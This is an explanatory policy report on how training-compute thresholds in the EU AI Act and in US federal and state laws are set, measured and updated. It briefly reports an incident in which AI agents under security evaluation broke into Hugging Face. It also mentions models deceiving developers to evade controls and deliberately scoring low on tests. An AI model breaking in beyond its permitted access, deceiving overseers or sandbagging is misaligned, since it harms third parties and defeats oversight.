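# Setting and Updating Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation When Spending and Efficiency Diverge

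## What a compute threshold is for and why its reach changes

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law places duties on an AI model or its developer. During training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and lawmakers have used that amount to identify the models that deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

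Both thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them, but the models that exceed them change. The number of these models depends on how much developers spend on training, and their capability depends on how much developers get out of each operation. A threshold that covered only the few most capable models in one year may cover dozens of unremarkable ones a few years later, and may also miss a model at the front of the field.

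### Operations, speed and money

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips will therefore cross any threshold if it runs for long enough.

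Heim and Koessler (2024) use the Nvidia A100 chip as an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 operations, and 10^26 would take 10,000 of them a year. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, so they need more hardware or more time.

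Turning operations into dollars takes a short formula, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimated dollar cost of a compute threshold depends heavily on the assumptions used. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed Nvidia's H100 chip working in a fast 8-bit number format, at 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour. That gives 3.47 million chip-hours and about $7 million for 10^25, and $69 million for 10^26. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raises the figures to $10 million and $104 million. Denain and Wu, pricing Chinese developers' runs, assumed a slower 16-bit format, 15 to 35% of peak speed for the main stage of training, and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The midpoints of those ranges give about $25 million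 for 10^25 and about $250 million for 10^26. Nearly all of the gap comes from the number format and the share of peak speed, not from chips becoming worse value, so anyone who defends a threshold by its dollar equivalent should state those two assumptions.

These sums cover only the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A run at the threshold is now a small expense for the largest developers. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $250 million run would be 2.5% of that.

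### The case for compute as a first filter

Regulators want to know about a risky model before it is in use, and preferably before it exists. Training compute is one of the few measurements available that early, because developers plan expensive runs in detail and calculate the number of operations in advance. A law can therefore use it to impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. A test of the finished model would come too late to trigger those duties.

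Heim and Koessler list further advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can confirm it without seeing a developer's data or code. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold leaves most start-ups and university groups out of scope without a special exemption. It is also hard to evade, because training with less compute produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same. On a capability test, by contrast, a developer can deliberately score low without giving up the capability.

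A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to what models can do. Researchers have found that more training compute has reliably meant lower loss, which is the size of a model's prediction errors. These patterns are called scaling laws. Lower loss has generally meant more capability, though less smoothly. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI article, the models that led up to GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scores rose well above chance. The link between capability and risk is looser still, since harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

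Heim and Koessler regard all three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk) as imperfect, and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk." They therefore propose that a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, not the operation count, should then decide which safeguards the developer must keep. Some precautions can start at the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler's general principle is that a measure can carry heavy duties if it is precise, but should carry only light and reversible ones if it is crude.

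Other fields of regulation work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments of online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, without treating that size as proof of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

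### Hooker's objection

The best-known attack on compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published in July 2024 by Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for any hard-coded number to work. She also points out that lawmakers never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. Such a choice would have been hard to justify, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

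Much of the evidence concerns small models overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and techniques that use compute while the model answers questions raise performance while adding little or nothing to training compute. Hooker also observes that two models with the same training compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

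The leaderboard comparison is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because parameters measure only a model's size. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a very large dataset can take as many operations to train as a bigger one trained on less. The comparison does show that methods improved quickly, which is enough to call a fixed threshold into question.

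Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but they reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. If it is used only to select models for closer scrutiny, compute can be loosely correlated with risk. They also expect the correlation to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

That reply works for harmless models caught by the threshold, because later tests can show that they are harmless and the developer can be exempted. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. A filter should be judged mainly on what it misses, and here the evidence has moved towards Hooker's view. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of the day, known as the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the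 frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. Capability had risen a long way in two and a half years, yet many of the models responsible were still below 10^26, the higher of the two legal thresholds.

This is a strong objection to setting the threshold at 10^26, but a weaker one to using compute thresholds at all. Anthropic recommended a lower threshold, 10^25, and Hooker proposed keeping thresholds but adjusting them automatically each year and combining compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, makes similar recommendations. The disagreement is over whether the threshold should rise or fall and how fast, which depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse.

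### Two relations

The first relation says where training compute comes from:

**training compute = dollars spent on the run × operations per dollar**

Operations per dollar depend on chip speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the rental price. Denain and Wu's middle values give about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, and Clark's give about 1.4 × 10^18. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. They also estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Dividing the second rate by the first gives nearly threefold annual growth in spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar rate for investment in the largest training run, which it measures by the purchase price of the hardware. Most of the growth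 in training compute has therefore come from bigger budgets, whose growth can stop much more suddenly than improvements in chips.

The second relation says what the compute is worth:

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, relative to a base year. It rises as methods and data improve. If it has quadrupled since the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer using the old methods would have needed that many operations to match it. Estimates of its growth range from a doubling every nine months, in research cited by the Institute for Law & AI article, to about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

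Effective compute is useful for reasoning about thresholds but awkward to write into law, because someone has to choose the measure on which old and new models count as equal, and the effective compute figure changes with that choice. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it, both for this reason and because checking it may require a developer's private technical details. Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures, in which a new model design might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A regulator who applied the largest developers' gains to small runs would then overrate the small models.

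A compute threshold is a limit on training compute, so spending and chip prices determine how many training runs exceed it. Algorithmic efficiency does not affect that number, but it changes what models trained above or below the threshold can do, and counting operations does not measure that change.

### Three aims that pull the line in different directions

People who support compute thresholds differ in their aims. Three are common, and each calls for its own rule.

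The **capability aim** is to cover every model above some level of ability, such as the ability to give real help with a cyberattack. That level corresponds to an amount of effective compute. As efficiency rises, developers reach it with fewer operations, so this aim requires an efficiency-adjusted threshold, which falls at the same rate.

The **leading-models aim** is to catch only the most advanced models at any time, on the reasoning that new dangers will appear there first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators should concentrate on these models and use compute to identify them. Under this aim, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow, so that it stays the same distance from the frontier. A frontier-linked threshold, set at some fraction of the largest run to date, does this automatically.

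The **few-developers aim** is to keep the number of regulated companies small, either to spare small firms or because the regulator has limited staff. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since many could already afford a $10 million training run. Growing budgets and cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed threshold every year, and the remedy is again to raise it.

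| Aim | What must stay constant | What moves the line | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Effective compute at the line | Rising algorithmic efficiency | Down |
| Leading models | Distance from the largest run | Growth of the largest runs | Up |
| Few developers | Number of companies above the line | Growing budgets, cheaper chips | Up |

In 2023 and 2024, one threshold could serve all three aims, because the most capable models were the ones trained with the most compute, and only a few rich companies could train them. After that, the thresholds that suit each aim diverge quickly. Suppose a threshold of 10^25 suits every aim at the start, efficiency doubles every nine months, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. After two years, the threshold would need to be about 1.6 × 10^24 to track capability and about 1.6 × 10^26 to track the leading models, a hundredfold difference.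 A regulator who left it at 10^25 would miss models that have the capability in question and catch others that are well behind the leaders.

The gap equals the growth in effective compute at the frontier, so either higher spending or better methods can widen it. If investors pull back and the largest runs stop growing, a threshold tied to those runs stays the same, while one tied to capability keeps falling as long as researchers keep finding better methods. If research stalls but budgets keep growing, the capability threshold stays the same and the others rise.

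Heim and Koessler describe the result as a possible dilemma for regulators. Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency brings it within reach of people with less money. In the example above, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from $25 million to about $4 million, and two years of chip improvements would nearly halve that. Start-ups and some academic groups come into scope at that price. A legislature therefore cannot use a single compute figure to pursue both the capability aim and the few-developers aim for long.

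If the concern is harm rather than capability itself, efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which the threshold might need to fall. It could fall more slowly if society gets better at coping with models of a given capability, or if defenders gain more from those models than attackers do. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. A regulator has to make these judgments from evidence about harm and cannot derive them from either relation.

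### Who pays when the line is in the wrong place

Whether a threshold is over-inclusive (covers models the rule was not meant for) or under-inclusive (misses models it was meant for) depends on the rule's aim. Suppose a threshold excludes a small firm's $4 million model that matches the leading models of two years ago. That exclusion is an error under the capability aim but correct under the leading-models aim. Arguments about whether a threshold is too high or too low often remain unresolved because the two sides have different aims in mind and have not said so.

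A threshold that covers harmless models subjects their developers to unnecessary testing, paperwork and delay, which burden small companies more than large ones. If regulators check the reports, they also have less time for riskier models, and Hooker notes that governments are already short of technical staff. The 2023 executive order may have covered models unnecessarily when it set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than its predecessors.

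Under-inclusion mostly harms people outside the industry, who are exposed to a model that nobody had to test, and the regulator, who does not find out about it in time. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

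Companies that a threshold covers by mistake know who they are, can estimate the expense, and have every reason to complain, while people who might be harmed by a model it misses do not know it yet. A regulator who waits for complaints before changing the threshold will therefore mostly hear reasons to raise it. When the threshold triggers only light duties, as Heim and Koessler recommend, an unnecessary notification does little harm, and there is a good case for setting the threshold lower than the complaints alone would suggest. That case is much weaker when the duties are heavy.

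## The thresholds in law and who can change them

The harm from a misplaced threshold depends partly on its role in the law. In the European Union, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the regulator can also include models that used less. In California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a regulated model, so the law excludes any model below that figure regardless of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above it cannot contest being regulated. The US federal government has adopted two thresholds since 2023 and enforces neither.

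| Law | Threshold | Further conditions | Main duties | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force, number unchanged; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
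| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate test for computing clusters | Report plans, security measures and test results | Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 operations | Only models whose developers keep the parameters private | Obtain a licence to export the parameters | Commerce Department | Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
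| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audits | State agency, from 2027 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish transparency reports, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Legislature | In force |
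| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus independent audits | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act sorts "general-purpose" models, which can do many different kinds of task, into two groups. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it generates text, images or video. Developers in the larger group mainly have to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to developers in the smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which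 is set by a threshold of 10^25 operations.

A model belongs to the smaller group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The operation count is only evidence of such capabilities. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the Commission's online guide to the law, a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Evaluators can also establish them with benchmarks and other technical tools, whatever the operation count.

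The compute threshold stays at 10^25 even as better models raise the bar for what counts as high-impact capabilities. On the natural reading of the definition, a model that matched the best of 2024 no longer has high-impact capabilities in 2026, because the best models have improved so much. It is still presumed to have them because its training compute is above 10^25. Each year of progress adds more such models.

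Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that a model will meet it. Because developers calculate the size of a run in advance, the two weeks can begin before training ends. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument should rest on what the model can do (the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer whose model has fallen well behind the leaders therefore has a good case, but it must make a separate case for each model, and Commission staff must read each one.

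The Commission can also correct the opposite error. It may designate a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which cost, time or energy use may help to estimate
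- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Compute is one of seven criteria the Commission considers when designating a model, so it could designate a very capable model trained with little compute on the basis of test results alone. A developer with new reasons may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

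The Commission can designate a model only if it knows that the model exists and is unusually capable, and it would learn this mainly from the developer's notification. A developer must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below 10^25. But Article 51 specifies no benchmark or passing score, so a developer below the threshold can easily conclude, or claim, that its model does not qualify. Designation will therefore work better for well-known models than for the obscure ones that the threshold was supposed to bring to the Commission's attention.

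The parts of Article 55 quoted in the compliance guide *GPAI models* require developers in the smaller group to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. Article 55 also requires them to protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

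### The Commission's power to amend

Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for changing the number. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block. The Commission should change the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and it may also add benchmarks and indicators.

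The article gives two examples of developments that might call for a change to the threshold: algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it under the capability aim, while cheaper operations are a reason to raise it under the few-developers aim. The wording alone would support a change in either direction.

The Commission has indicated that updates should serve the leading-models aim, which fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it wrote that an update should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It also estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and described the developers of systemic-risk models as "a handful of companies".

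In late November 2026 the Service Desk's text still gave the figure as 10^25, although whether to change it is disputed. EU legislators could have changed it that year, when they amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that Parliament adopted the package in June and describes its changes as more cosmetic than real. The Service Desk labels new and amended passages, and Article 51 has no such label.

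### Two federal thresholds that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover training plans, the physical and digital security of the model, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

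A second test covered hardware. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That last figure is a speed, whereas the thresholds for models count total operations. A cluster at exactly that speed would need about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its peak, or about 29 days at 40% of its peak. A cluster a tenth as large would fall below the hardware threshold, but at the same 40% it could still train a model in less than a year that was reportable under the model test.

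The order combined the tests in its rules on foreign customers who rent American computers to train models that could help with cyberattacks. The 10^26 threshold applied to these models only if the training took place on a cluster that also met the hardware test. Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers were learning to spread training over several sites, which might put a frontier model outside such rules.

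In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had used the same figure in a second federal measure, the AI Diffusion Framework, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of AI model parameters. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the parameters of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were exempt. So were private models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because a foreign buyer could already download something better. As open-weight models improved, the exemption would have covered more of the models above 10^26 without any official changing the number.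 On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it.

### California's adjustable threshold

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed its first frontier-model bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, build in a way to shut the model down completely, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2026.

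Because a model had to pass both tests, the bill's real threshold was whichever was higher:

**effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar)**

Which test determines coverage depends on the price of compute. With Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, $100 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations. Any run above 10^26 then costs well over $100 million, so the cost test excludes none of them. With Clark's assumptions, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 would cost about $83 million, so the law would not cover it even though it exceeds the compute threshold.

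The cost test would have mattered more every year. If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year, $100 million buys 10^26 operations in less than three years, even on Denain and Wu's assumptions. From then on, the effective threshold rises 1.4-fold a year without amendment, and slightly faster with the bill's yearly inflation adjustment. This simple form of automatic indexing suits the few-developers aim, because most firms still can't afford a $100 million run. It works against the capability aim, which requires a falling threshold.

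SB 1047 addressed some of the problems with measuring cost. The bill required developers to use average market prices for rented computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips could not report a lower internal figure, and a later fall in prices could not take a model out of scope. Developers still made the estimate themselves, though it had to be reasonable, and they needed to forecast how efficiently their chips would run.

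The bill also made the compute figure adjustable. The state's Government Operations Agency was to issue regulations updating it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection, that the bill was under-inclusive, applies equally to the law he signed exactly a year later.

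### SB 53's fixed threshold

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of cost. The count, which is difficult to do in practice, includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it knows that the law applies before the run is over.

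Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments for the public when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

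Training compute determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue affects only how much a frontier developer must do. A company with $50 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer if it has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations. A new company that has trained such a model with investors' money is one, but it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes the law's threshold.

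The duties also apply to individual models. A large developer must cover its frontier models in its framework and report incidents involving them. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving its other models. A developer that has crossed the threshold once can therefore release more capable models trained with less compute and have no duty to report incidents involving them. McCandlish had this gap in mind when he blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

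Even with a lower threshold, the law might not have required that break-in to be reported. The reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, which generally have to involve an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawmakers who want such incidents reported would have to change the definition as well as the threshold.

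An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In September 2025, the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), listed the removal of the power among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

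### California's yearly review

The department must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that on whether to update three definitions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives a goal for each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. In forming its recommendations, the department has to take five things into account:

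1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance. The department must align with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before they train or release a model that the law will apply to them, the earlier the better.
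4. How complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simple tests.
5. Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three considerations favour a count of operations, which is simple, known in advance and open to outside checking. A capability test does badly on the third consideration because it needs a finished model, while a revenue test does well on all three. The list in SB 53 does not mention the danger from models below the threshold, although the legislature recognised in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

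The goal for "frontier model" is harder to apply than it looked in 2025. The law does not settle whether the frontier means the largest training runs or the most capable models. If it means the largest runs, the department should recommend a higher threshold as those runs grow. If it means the most capable models, Anthropic's disclosure that some of its leading 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations supports a lower threshold or a different test.

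The first consideration could shift much of the decision from California to Congress, because the department would have to follow a federal definition closely if one passed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a draft federal bill, released an updated version in November 2026. Other states' laws are not on the list of considerations, so the department has no duty to coordinate with New York or Illinois, which use the same number.

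The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which may ignore its report. The threshold stays at 10^26 until the state enacts another law. The department accepted public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed due dates every January from 2027 to 2039 and showed that the department had not yet filed a report.

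### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembled SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, as well as models made from them by knowledge distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An amendment in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's definitions, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

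Deleting the cost test widens the law to cover runs above 10^26 operations that cost less than $100 million, which will become more common as prices fall. The other deletion narrows the law, because the distillation clause was the only part that covered models below the compute threshold. It applied to models that acquired much of their ability from a larger one but took few operations to train.

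The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, differs from California's law mainly in how the state enforces it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. From January 2028, the office will publish a yearly report in which it may recommend changes to the law. The office can also make rules, but the 10^26 figure is in the statutory definition, and no clause there lets the office change it.

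Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the act's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California and New York. The act's main addition is a compulsory independent audit. The version that one chamber had passed, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also required the state's emergency management agency to report every year from January 2029, with any recommended changes.

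A company that operates in all three states benefits from having one definition to follow. But if the number is wrong, three legislatures would have to correct it.

### How long a change would take

The EU has the quickest process now in force for correcting a threshold when spending or efficiency departs from its expected path. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but must first consult experts from the member states. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year, it will double in those six months, so a new threshold could be out of date by a factor of two when it takes effect. Drafting and consultation would add to the delay.

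The full legislative process is not always much slower. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 and Parliament adopted it seven months later. But legislators were hurrying to postpone other parts of the AI Act before those parts took effect, and a change to the threshold might not get the same priority.

California will normally take longer. Bills there usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If legislators act on the department's first report during 2027, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, and the public comments behind it would be at least 19 months old. In 19 months, the compute used in the largest training run would grow about ninefold at a rate of fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency would grow about fourfold if it doubles every nine months, and about seventeenfold if it grows sixfold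 a year. A threshold that was right when recommended in June 2026 could therefore be too high or too low, depending on its aim, by roughly a factor of ten when it became law. The legislature can act sooner through an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or by attaching the change to a budget bill.

New York showed that a state can amend such a law quickly. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act amendment on 6 January 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 80 days later, on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the governor had negotiated the amendment with legislators beforehand, and the law does not take effect until January 2027. Without such an agreement, an amendment could take far longer or fail.

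Rules that agencies can change alone are even quicker to update, but they can also be easier to abolish. In the US, the Secretary of Commerce could have revised the executive order's figures without a vote in Congress, but a new president could also abolish them in a day without one. SB 1047's yearly regulations might have been a reasonable compromise, since an agency would have chosen the figure, but only the legislature could have repealed the law. California considered giving an official some control over scope in both SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53, and rejected it each time.

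The EU can cover a single dangerous model without changing its threshold, because the Commission can designate that model individually. California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent power. The closest proposal is in California, where recommendations that the governor's office released in November 2026 would let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

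## Measuring the training compute of a model

A developer usually determines for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. It can count training operations from the model's design or from the hardware used, but neither method gives an exact total. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The choice of method matters less than the earlier decision about which operations to count.

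### Counting from the model's design

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token first passes forward through the model, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens**

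Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 3% below the EU threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and American thresholds.

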